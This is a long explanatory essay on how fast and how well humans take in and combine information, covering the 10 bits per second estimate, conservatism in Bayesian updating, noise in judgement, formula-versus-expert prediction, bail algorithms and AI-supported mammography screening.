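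The estimates for the typist and the cones also rest on different assumptions. Zheng and Meister count one bit per character for the typist because English is predictable. Treating the letters as independent and equally likely would have given 47 bits per second. But their figure for the cones treats every cone as independent, although neighbouring cones usually receive similar light and a scene seldom changes much within a twentieth of a second. They acknowledge that sensory cells rarely work at full capacity. The information in an ordinary scene must therefore be well below a billion bits per second, though still far above ten.

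### Walking, balance and other unconscious control

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks and memories, though, he found the argument "pretty airtight". In 2025, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Cook (2026) cites it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* as an example of the resistance to Zheng and Meister's estimate.

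Zheng and Meister also respond to the objection that some people have photographic memory. They cite an artist who drew a city after a 45-minute helicopter flight. Even if the artist had placed 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 styles, that would be 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. The one report that points to a much higher rate, about 100 bits per second, concerned a single person, and no supporting reports have appeared since 1970. Their discussion of unconscious processing is mainly about how much the visual system learns from the scenes it is exposed to, so it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point about balance.

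It is hard to say how much balance would add. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, models the body as 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, updated 10 times a second. That takes 14 × 10 × log₂10, or about 465 bits per second, to describe. But joints move together, and a person's posture changes little in a tenth of a second, so controlling the body must take less information. Oulasvirta, Roos and colleagues (2013), in *Information Capacity of Full-Body Movements*, suggest a better method. A person repeats a sequence of movements, and the researchers remove the overlap between linked joints, such as the wrist and elbow. They then calculate how much information the repetitions share, to count only what the person can reproduce.

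*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) shows that, in theory, a controller needs information at least as fast as the system would become unpredictable if left alone. Suppose that without steering, the range of equally likely positions for a car in its lane would double every second. Each doubling adds one bit of entropy, so the driver needs at least one bit per second to keep the uncertainty from growing, however detailed the view through the windscreen. A tripping body would need more bits per second than a standing one because it becomes unpredictable much faster.

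The joystick experiment suggests that Sauerbrei is right about the total. Following one target along one line took up to 12 bits per second, and a person who walks over rough ground while talking has to control many joints and choose words. So the whole nervous system probably handles far more than 10 bits per second of useful information.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use. Each turn requires precise work from the fingers, muscles and sense of touch, but that work carries out a choice already made, so it adds no bits to the total. On this reading, 10 bits per second is the speed at which people update their choices, and the spinal cord, practised routines and the body itself do much of the work of carrying them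 out. Jiang presents no new measurement and leaves open whether the brain forms plans at a faster rate without their reaching behaviour. Still, this seems the best way to understand the figure, and it fits Sauerbrei's view that the argument is strong for conscious tasks.

### Why discarding most of the input need not be wasteful

An ideal observer also discards nearly all the information it receives. In the experiment with solid objects, the picture contained thousands of points of light and dark, but the answer was one of four shapes, so a perfect answer carried only two bits. The ideal observer uses every informative point to choose the shape, then reports only its choice. A person who did the same would be 100 percent efficient, with a throughput of two bits per picture.

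Zheng and Meister's own example, the early image-recognition program AlexNet, illustrates the same point. It assigns a photograph of 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 categories, which takes 10 bits. A better program would make fewer mistakes, but each answer would still contain no more than 10 bits. The ratio of input to output therefore doesn't measure how efficiently anyone uses evidence, since it would be just as large for an observer who kept the wrong 10 bits.

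Much of the input is also repetitive. If a wall is white at one point, it is probably white at the next, and it will probably still be white a second later. Lam and Zénon argue that the brain needs almost no resources to encode predictable input and can reserve them for surprises. The rest of the input is often irrelevant to the task, as the grain of the desk is to a typist copying a letter.

### What the low rate does limit

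The rate matters when there is more relevant evidence than a person can get through. A book of 90,000 words has about 450,000 characters. Reading it at 45 characters a second, the fast end of Zheng and Meister's range, takes nearly three hours, and reading a hundred such books takes about seven working weeks. Speed readers can reach about 60 characters a second, but they understand less. The same limit caps how much a person could deliberately memorise in a lifetime.

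This limit also restricts how many possibilities people can consider. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, although a player who could follow many lines at once would have a huge advantage. At a party, people follow one conversation and lose the others. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each, the gap between the information rates of the senses and behaviour would be less striking.

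A better connection to a computer may not help much. Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, is meant to overcome the slowness of communicating through the fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and that a telephone would work just as well. Jiang expects implants to bring real gains at first, especially for people with paralysis, but thinks the speed at which people form and confirm their intentions will increasingly limit further progress.

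People can learn more in the same time, without a faster brain, by choosing better questions or better things to read. In Twenty Questions, a question that divides the remaining possibilities in half yields one bit, and twenty such questions can single out one thing among a million. A player who starts by guessing one of the million at random can expect to gain only about 0.00002 bits from that guess, even though hearing the yes or no takes just as long.

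It is less clear whether a brain could also run faster by working differently. Zheng and Meister doubt that a shortage of neurons forces people to do one thing at a time. A realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, used 650,000 units, equivalent to the neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister suspect that the limit was partly inherited from early animals, whose brains had to steer one body towards one source of food at a time.

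If so, a differently organised mind might think along several lines at once with the same number of neurons. But Zheng and Meister also suggest that billions of neurons may already be used for switching between tasks. Making tea involves about 45 separate subtasks, and people switch between such tasks as fast as they can move their eyes, each time connecting different senses, memories and movements. If switching does use that many neurons, the spare capacity would be smaller than the comparison with fruit flies implies. The researchers call for experiments with rapid, varied tasks to test this.

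## How far people revise their beliefs when evidence arrives

In the 1960s, psychologists began using bags of poker chips to measure how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence they have taken in. In his 1968 paper *Conservatism in human information processing*, the psychologist Ward Edwards asked readers to imagine two bags. One holds 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and the other holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

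Most people say 70 or 80 percent, but the right answer is about 97 percent. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the bag is mostly red as if it is mostly blue, and a blue chip counts just as much the other way. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, and the other four red chips give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The odds started even, so they should now be about 30 to 1, or 97 percent.

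Each chip is worth log₂(7/3), or 1.22 bits, so the four chips that remain are worth 4.9 bits. An answer of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, or 1.6 bits, so someone who gives that answer has treated the evidence as if it had about a third of its real weight. An answer of 70 percent would be right after a single red chip.

Edwards called this conservatism. He found that people's opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule prescribes, but not far enough. If people always fell short by the same proportion, conservatism would waste no evidence. When the odds start even, someone who gives all evidence a third of its weight still picks the more likely bag, and anyone who knew of the habit could triple the bits to recover the right odds. But conservatism would still harm decisions that require confidence. A surgeon who operates only at odds of 10 to 1 or better would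 not operate if she judged the odds to be 3 to 1, even if the evidence justified 30 to 1.

People don't discount all evidence by the same factor. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) describes a 1972 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that used two decks of cards. Two thirds of the cards in one deck carried a certain mark, compared with one third in the other. Separate groups of people considered samples of different sizes, always with twice as many marked cards as unmarked ones.

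| Marked and unmarked cards drawn | Correct answer | Median answer | Weight given to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% | 54% |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% | 31% |
| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 6% |

People seem to have judged by the proportion of marked cards and ignored how many cards there were. This wastes evidence, because their answers stayed the same when the sample grew tenfold, and no rescaling can recover the right odds from such answers. Other experiments have found that sample size has some influence. Benjamin pooled the results and found that doubling a sample without changing its proportions raised people's belief, measured in bits, by only about a third, when it should have doubled it.

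### Separating the evidence from the prior

People can also misuse what they knew beforehand. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a model that measures the two errors separately:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Under Bayes' rule, c and d are both 1. If c is below 1, the person gives the new evidence too little weight. If d is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight. This second error is called base-rate neglect because the prior is often a base rate, such as how common a disease is.

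In the earlier trick coin example, the prior was 3 bits against the trick coin and four heads supplied 4 bits in its favour, so the right answer is 1 bit in favour, or odds of 2 to 1. A person with a c of 0.5 and a d of 1 gets 2 − 3 = −1 bit and still thinks the coin is probably ordinary. A person with a c of 1 and a d of 0.5 gets 2.5 bits, or odds of nearly 6 to 1 for the trick coin. A person who halves both gets half a bit, or 1.4 to 1, which is closer to the right answer than the other two. Because the two errors can partly cancel, researchers who want to measure c usually start with even odds. The log of even odds is zero, so d has no effect.

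Benjamin pooled the experiments that reported enough detail:

| Type of experiment | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample shown at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Whole sample shown at once, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Only one chip or card shown | 0.70 | not estimated |
| Chips or cards shown one after another | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The figure of 0.20 depends on the problems that researchers chose, so it doesn't mean that people generally use a fifth of the evidence. Many of the problems supplied large samples and a lot of evidence, and people underreact most in those. They come much closer to the right answer with a single chip or card, especially when they are paid for accuracy (the average c is then 0.86). In Edwards's problem, a c of 0.38 would turn the 4.9 bits of evidence into 1.9 bits, or a probability of 78 percent, which is within the range of answers he reported.

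When evidence comes in a sequence, each revised belief becomes the prior for the next revision, so base-rate neglect makes old evidence fade. With a d of 0.88, a chip keeps 28 percent of its original influence after ten more chips. Several experiments have found that the latest evidence counts for more than evidence from the middle of a sequence. Others have found that the earliest evidence also counts for more than evidence from the middle, which fading cannot explain. In some studies, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer when a new signal arrived.

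### Overreaction to weak evidence

Conservatism is hard to reconcile with the everyday experience of people jumping to conclusions. Phillips and Edwards (1966) reported an early clue in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. They found that people were less conservative when each chip was less informative. But few researchers then tested very weak evidence. Benjamin's survey listed more than 500 sets of trials with two equally informative signals, and the more common signal appeared at least 60 percent of the time in all of them.

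*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) filled this gap with an online experiment on 500 people. A computer picked one of two decks at random. One deck might hold 915 diamonds and 750 spades, and the other the reverse. Participants saw the suit of one card and stated the chance that it came from each deck. The more common suit made up between 50.5 and 95 percent of a deck, giving 16 strengths of evidence.

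People overreacted when the right answer was below about 64 percent and underreacted when it was above. The pattern fits a simple curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this curve, people treat a card that justifies 55 percent as if it justified 56.5, and a card that justifies 90 percent as if it justified 83. They treated the very weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. When participants could pay to see cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

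Augenblick and colleagues think people can tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough sense of its strength, so their estimates shift towards the strength they normally expect. As this explanation predicts, participants whose answers varied more also overreacted more to weak evidence and underreacted more to strong evidence.

Small stakes and unfamiliar decks of cards might have produced these errors, so the researchers also looked at markets. Nobody knows the right odds for a football match at half-time, but the researchers could test market prices without knowing them. If p is the probability of an event, the uncertainty about it is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. When someone follows Bayes' rule, the squares of their changes in belief must, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty. If a belief goes straight from 50 to 100 percent, the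 squared change is 0.5², or 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty. If it first goes to 80 percent and back to 50, the squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25, or 0.43. This can sometimes happen by chance to someone who follows Bayes' rule, but a market where it happens regularly is overreacting.

In betting and options markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was less informative. Close to the outcome, when news was more informative, they moved too little or about the right amount. The data covered more than 5 million bets on five sports and over 4 million daily prices for options on the American stock market. Option prices are an imperfect record of belief because they also reflect traders' dislike of risk, but they are consistent with the experiment's results.

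How far people revise their beliefs also depends on the type of question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer the underlying situation or to forecast what would happen next. Participants underreacted in their inferences and overreacted in their forecasts, so probably no single value of c describes a person.

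### Doubt about one's own reasoning

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, examined whether people know when they are handling a problem badly. They gave 500 people problems with two bags of coloured balls, varying the base rate, the mixture in the bags and the number of balls drawn. After each answer, participants rated how certain they were that it was within one percentage point of the best possible answer. They expressed some doubt about 93 percent of their answers.

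People with more doubt gave answers closer to 50 percent. As doubt rose from zero to 50 percent, the weight they gave the base rate fell from 0.69 to 0.43, and the weight they gave the evidence fell from 0.37 to about 0.27. Making some problems harder, by writing their numbers as sums to be worked out, increased doubt by 48 percent and pushed answers further towards 50 percent. The problems were otherwise the same, so conservatism and base-rate neglect get worse when the calculation is harder and cannot be fixed habits.

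Enke and Graeber conclude that people who find a problem too complex to solve precisely fall back on an intermediate answer. This can explain a good part of conservatism, but not overreaction to weak evidence. When the correct answer is 55 percent, someone drawn towards 50 would answer less than 55, but people answered more. People also don't recognise all their errors. Those who expressed no doubt still gave the evidence barely a third of the weight it deserved, and doubt was only weakly correlated with how far answers were from the correct one.

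### Random error in combining evidence

All these results describe average answers, and a person whose average is right can still be wrong most of the time. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues measured how much people's judgements vary and where the variation comes from. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted, striped patterns, about three a second. The patterns came from one of two or three "decks" that favoured different angles but overlapped a great deal, and participants had to name the deck. They did markedly worse than an ideal observer, which adds up the log-likelihoods from all the patterns and picks the deck with the highest total.

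Participants might have misperceived the angles, made mistakes in weighing and adding the evidence, or failed to act on the total. Errors in choosing a response happen once per trial, so their size shouldn't depend on the number of patterns. But the variability of people's choices grew steadily as the number of patterns increased. Misperception could explain that growth only if people confused angles about 20 degrees apart, and when asked to judge only the last pattern, they could distinguish angles about 2.4 degrees apart. Using a model that included all three sources of error, Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 89 percent of the variability in one experiment and 96 percent in another to mistakes in weighing and adding the evidence.

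To separate consistent bias from noise, they showed people every sequence twice, at different times and without telling them about the repeats, a test that Wyart later recommended for perception in general. About a third of the shortfall came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent patterns, and two thirds came from noise. In the task with two decks, noise alone destroyed 29 percent of the information in each pattern, so a person would need roughly 14 patterns to learn what a noiseless observer learns from ten.

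Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much apparent noise comes from reasoning with the wrong method. Someone who relies on irrelevant details will give different answers as those details change, even with no randomness in the brain. Showing the identical sequence twice largely rules this out, because the details are the same both times. But if a participant changes strategy halfway through, or attends to different patterns the second time, the difference still counts as noise. Two thirds is therefore best taken as an upper estimate of true randomness.

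People may also fail to allow for this noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) had people judge the average angle of several striped patterns. They argue that people allow for noise in their senses but not for the noise they add when combining varied pieces of information. That fits poorly with Enke and Graeber's finding that people who expressed more doubt also gave more variable answers to repeated problems. But the correlation was modest (0.30), so people may notice some of their noise and miss the rest.

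Noise is harder to correct than conservatism. People who know they revise their beliefs too little can revise them more, but they can't adjust for random errors without knowing the direction of each one. Random errors cancel out when many answers are averaged, which affects how to interpret the best-known evidence that people reason well.

### Predictions about everyday things

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict familiar quantities from a single observation, such as how much a film will earn in total given its earnings so far, or how long a man who is now 18 will live. They calculated the best predictions from real records and compared them with people's median answers.

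Suppose something lasts for a total time T and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it has lasted for a time t. The probability of finding it at that moment is proportional to 1/T for any T greater than t. An ideal observer multiplies this by the prior probability of each T and predicts the median of the resulting distribution. The best strategy therefore depends on the prior. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the best prediction for a young man is close to that average, and for a man of 96 it is a few years past 96. Many films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. If the prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^(−γ), the best prediction is what the film has already earned multiplied by a constant, 2^(1/γ).

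The median answers followed the right pattern for each kind of quantity and were mostly close to the best predictions. People overestimated how long pharaohs reigned, but seemed to know the general shape of the distribution. This is strong evidence that people don't ignore priors altogether. They may use priors well when they have learned them from experience, but badly when an experimenter states them as percentages. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, note that in perception people also combine past experience with noisy sensory information in ways that sometimes match the ideal quantitatively.

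Experimental methods may have shaped psychologists' opinion of human reasoning. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How experimental methods shaped views on human competence and rationality*, examined 604 experiments and found that after 1974 researchers mostly described situations to people in words instead of letting them learn from experience.

But the everyday predictions reflect what people know more than how well they handle new evidence. Each question supplied only one observation, and conservatism is worst when people have to combine a dozen conflicting ones. Taking the median also removes most of the random error, which Drugowitsch and colleagues found to be the larger part of the problem. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that a group's answers could look optimal even if each member remembered only a few relevant cases, so most members may predict less accurately than the group.

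### Counts instead of percentages

Base-rate neglect is most familiar from word problems like this one. One percent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6 percent of women without cancer. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer? A positive result is 8.3 times as probable if she has cancer as if she does not, which is 3.1 bits of evidence for cancer. The prior odds are 6.6 bits against, so the final odds are 3.5 bits against, or a probability of about 8 percent. Many people give a far higher figure.

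Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, expressed such problems in natural frequencies, the counts that someone would get by observing cases one at a time. For example, out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. People used Bayesian reasoning to reach 16 percent of their answers when the problems gave probabilities, and 46 percent when they gave natural frequencies.

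The counts help because they already include the base rate. Cancer is rare, so only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have it, and people only need to divide 8 by 103. The improvement suggests that many people who fail the original problem understand the question but cannot work out the answer from percentages. This is a substantial defence of human reasoning, because outside a laboratory people encounter cases more often than they encounter conditional probabilities.

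Most people still get these problems wrong. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled later studies and found that natural frequencies raised the success rate from 4 to 24 percent. Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and a colleague report that many people turn the counts back into probabilities before trying to solve the problem (chapter in Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019, *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*).

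A lack of natural frequencies also does little to explain conservatism or overreaction. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants saw on screen how many diamonds and spades were in each deck. If one deck had 915 diamonds and the other had 750, they could calculate that a diamond had a 915 in 1,665 chance of coming from the first. They still overreacted to cards that gave weak evidence and underreacted to cards that gave strong evidence.

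## How well experts combine the information they already have

In the experiments with poker chips, researchers could calculate the right answer because they had set the odds. The odds are unknown for a psychiatric patient or a loan applicant, so psychologists often compare the expert with a formula that receives the same cues, such as test scores or entries in a case file. If the formula predicts the outcome better, the expert failed to use some of the information in the cues. The formula is rarely the best one possible, so the comparison shows only the minimum that the expert missed.

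### Clinical and statistical prediction

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, usually an equation, so the same facts always lead to the same prediction.

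The psychologist Paul Meehl began this research with his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that Meehl summarised 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people did.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' medical and psychological predictions with mechanical ones, made by formula. The mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly better in eight, or 6 percent. Other ways of counting raised the experts' share to as much as 16 percent. The experts' experience made little difference.

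A 10 percent advantage means that a formula gets about 66 cases right where an expert gets 60. That is modest, but many of these experts had trained for years, and the formulas take almost no effort to apply. In seven of the eight studies where the experts did better, they also had more information than the formula, so those seven don't show that experts combined the same cues better.

### The lens model equation

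An expert may predict badly because they give the cues the wrong weights or because they apply sensible weights inconsistently. Researchers separate these two problems with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed and others put into mathematical form in 1964.

Suppose a loan officer looks at five financial ratios for each of 100 companies and rates how likely each company is to stay solvent. A researcher fits two equations to the ratios, one to predict how the companies actually fared and one to predict the officer's ratings. Each equation is a weighted sum of the five ratios. The researcher then calculates four correlations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

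- R_e, the predictability of the outcome, is the correlation between the first equation's predictions and what happened.
- R_s, the officer's consistency, is the correlation between the second equation's predictions and the officer's ratings.
- G, the officer's knowledge, is the correlation between the two equations' predictions.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two equations. It is above zero if the officer uses something helpful that the equations miss, such as news about a company or a combination of two ratios.

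The officer's accuracy, r_a, is the correlation between the ratings and what happened:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.) The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. The equation then gives

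0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53

People's average accuracy was actually 0.55. The two figures differ slightly because an average of products isn't the same as a product of averages.

Someone who gave the cues the best weights and applied them consistently would reach a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome. To compare this with the efficiencies in earlier sections, we can treat the cues as independent and equally good measurements of the outcome. The amount of evidence needed to reach a correlation of r is then proportional to r²/(1 − r²), which is 0.43 for the average judge and 1.66 for someone using the best weights. That person would therefore need only about 26 percent of the evidence to match the average judge. This estimate is rough, because real cues overlap and an equation predicts the cases used to fit it better than new ones.

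Wrong weights and inconsistency reduce people's accuracy by about the same amount. Raising either G or R_s to 1 would increase the main term of the equation from 0.51 to about 0.64.

People weight cues less well when there are more of them. G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. It was highest, at 0.91, when all the cues should have been weighted equally, and fell to 0.80 when each cue should have counted for more than all the lesser ones combined. People were also less consistent in those latter tasks. Neither G nor R_s was related to how predictable the outcome was, so a low score on an unpredictable outcome is not a sign that someone reasoned worse than usual.

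### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The equation fitted to the loan officer's ratings can also rate new companies in the officer's place, a practice psychologists call bootstrapping. The equation contains information only about how the officer weighs the ratios, not about which companies failed. Yet such models usually predict better than the people whose judgments they were fitted to.

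The lens model equation explains how this is possible. A model applies the officer's weights the same way every time, so R_s becomes 1 and accuracy becomes G × R_e, which is 0.64 with the averages above. The model loses the 0.02 that came from C but gains 0.13 by being consistent.

Lewis Goldberg tested the idea in 1970 with 29 clinicians, who had used 11 scores from a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The models were more accurate than most of the clinicians, though not by much. Robyn Dawes collected this and similar results in a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The figures below are correlations with the outcome:

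| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

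A computer chose the size of each random weight by chance, and people chose only its direction, so that higher test scores counted in a student's favour. These weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. So little of the models' success came from subtle expertise captured in the judges' weights. It was enough to know which cues mattered and in which direction, and to add them up the same way every time.

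Kaufmann and Wittmann examined 52 tasks in which people got no feedback on their accuracy. Models beat the people they copied in 42 of them, by an average of 0.07. The advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the studies raised the overall advantage to 0.23. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) had criticised earlier reviews for not making such corrections properly. But the corrected figure is an estimate of the advantage if researchers could measure everything without error, so an employer who replaced a judge with a model today should expect something closer to 0.07.

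### Noise between judges and within them

R_s is an imperfect measure of consistency. It is low when someone rates the same company differently on different days, but also when someone consistently applies a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce. Researchers can tell the two apart by showing people the same cases twice, as Drugowitsch and colleagues did with striped patterns.

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes such variation in American courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and the same judge treats cases differently from day to day.

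*Noise* discusses a study from 1981 in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years over the same offender. Kahneman and colleagues divide this variation into two parts:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise arises because some judges are harsher overall, and pattern noise because judges disagree about which offenders deserve harsher treatment. Pattern noise also includes passing influences such as a judge's mood. In the sentencing study, each type of noise had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, so their combined standard deviation was √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years.

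Replacing a judge with a model of that judge removes only the passing influences. The model's sentences are just as harsh as the judge's and reflect the same peculiar views about particular offenders. Removing the differences between judges would require averaging several judges' opinions or applying one formula to every case.

### Predicting which defendants will return to court

In the United States, judges decide whether a defendant should await trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared these decisions with a machine-learning algorithm's predictions, using about 750,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. The law there required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted that. It used the defendant's age, current charge and past record, which the judges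 also had, and left out race and sex.

The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. If the algorithm recommends releasing someone whom a judge detained, no record can show whether the algorithm or the judge was right.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest for detention. This leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released, and all their outcomes are known. The algorithm chose better if fewer of them missed their court dates than did the strict judge's 80, and the actual data showed that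 it did choose better.

This method can test only stricter policies, because it never involves releasing anyone whom the lenient judge detained. To estimate the gain across all cases, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, following the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more failures to appear. These figures are less certain than the comparison of judges, because a judge may have detained someone for a good reason that wasn't in the file. The researchers also checked how much the gains would shrink if detained defendants were riskier than their records suggest.

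Judges made their clearest mistakes with the highest-risk defendants. They released nearly half of the 1 percent whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear, compared with about 15 percent of released defendants overall. This result does not depend on any assumptions about detained defendants.

The aims judges might have had besides getting people back to court, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups more equally, don't explain their choices. Kleinberg and colleagues found that release rules based on the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined while also narrowing racial disparities.

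### Radiologists with and without AI support

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women aged 40 to 74 to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The system also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

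Screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer both with and without AI, so the radiologists using AI found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

Efficiency can be roughly calculated from these figures. The standard conversion gives a D of 3.03 for the radiologists with AI support and 2.81 for those without it. The square of 2.81/3.03 is 0.86. Because AI-supported reading isn't ideal either, the radiologists without it used at most about 86 percent of the evidence in the images. The conversion assumes that the impressions made by healthy and cancerous breasts follow bell curves with equal spread, which may not be quite true.

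The trial counted cancers that appeared between screenings as missed. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial established that AI support was no worse on this measure, but the 12 percent reduction was too small to rule out chance. It also tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how well the AI or a single radiologist would do alone.

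### When ignoring cues improves predictions

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton challenge the assumption that using more cues is always better. Anyone who learns from a limited number of cases may mistake accidents in those cases for real patterns. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

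Bias is how far off the predictions would be if they were averaged over the many different samples a person could have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions depend on which sample the person saw. A simple rule tends to have more bias but less variance, because it has fewer weights to estimate.

Suppose giving every cue the same weight produces a squared bias of 2 and no variance, since there is nothing to estimate, while fitting the weights to n past cases produces no bias but a variance of 60/n. The fitted weights then predict worse than equal weights with 20 past cases, when their variance is 3, but better with 60, when it is 1. The variance from estimating weights is probably why equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four rows of Dawes's table.

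A simple rule can predict well while ignoring most of the cues. In a strategy called take-the-best, a person judging which of two cities has more homeless people checks the most reliable cue first and goes on to the next only if the first doesn't distinguish the cities. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested this rule against multiple regression, the standard method for fitting weights, on 20 real problems. On the cases used for fitting, regression was right 77 percent of the time and take-the-best 75 percent. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71 percent of the time and regression 68 percent. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

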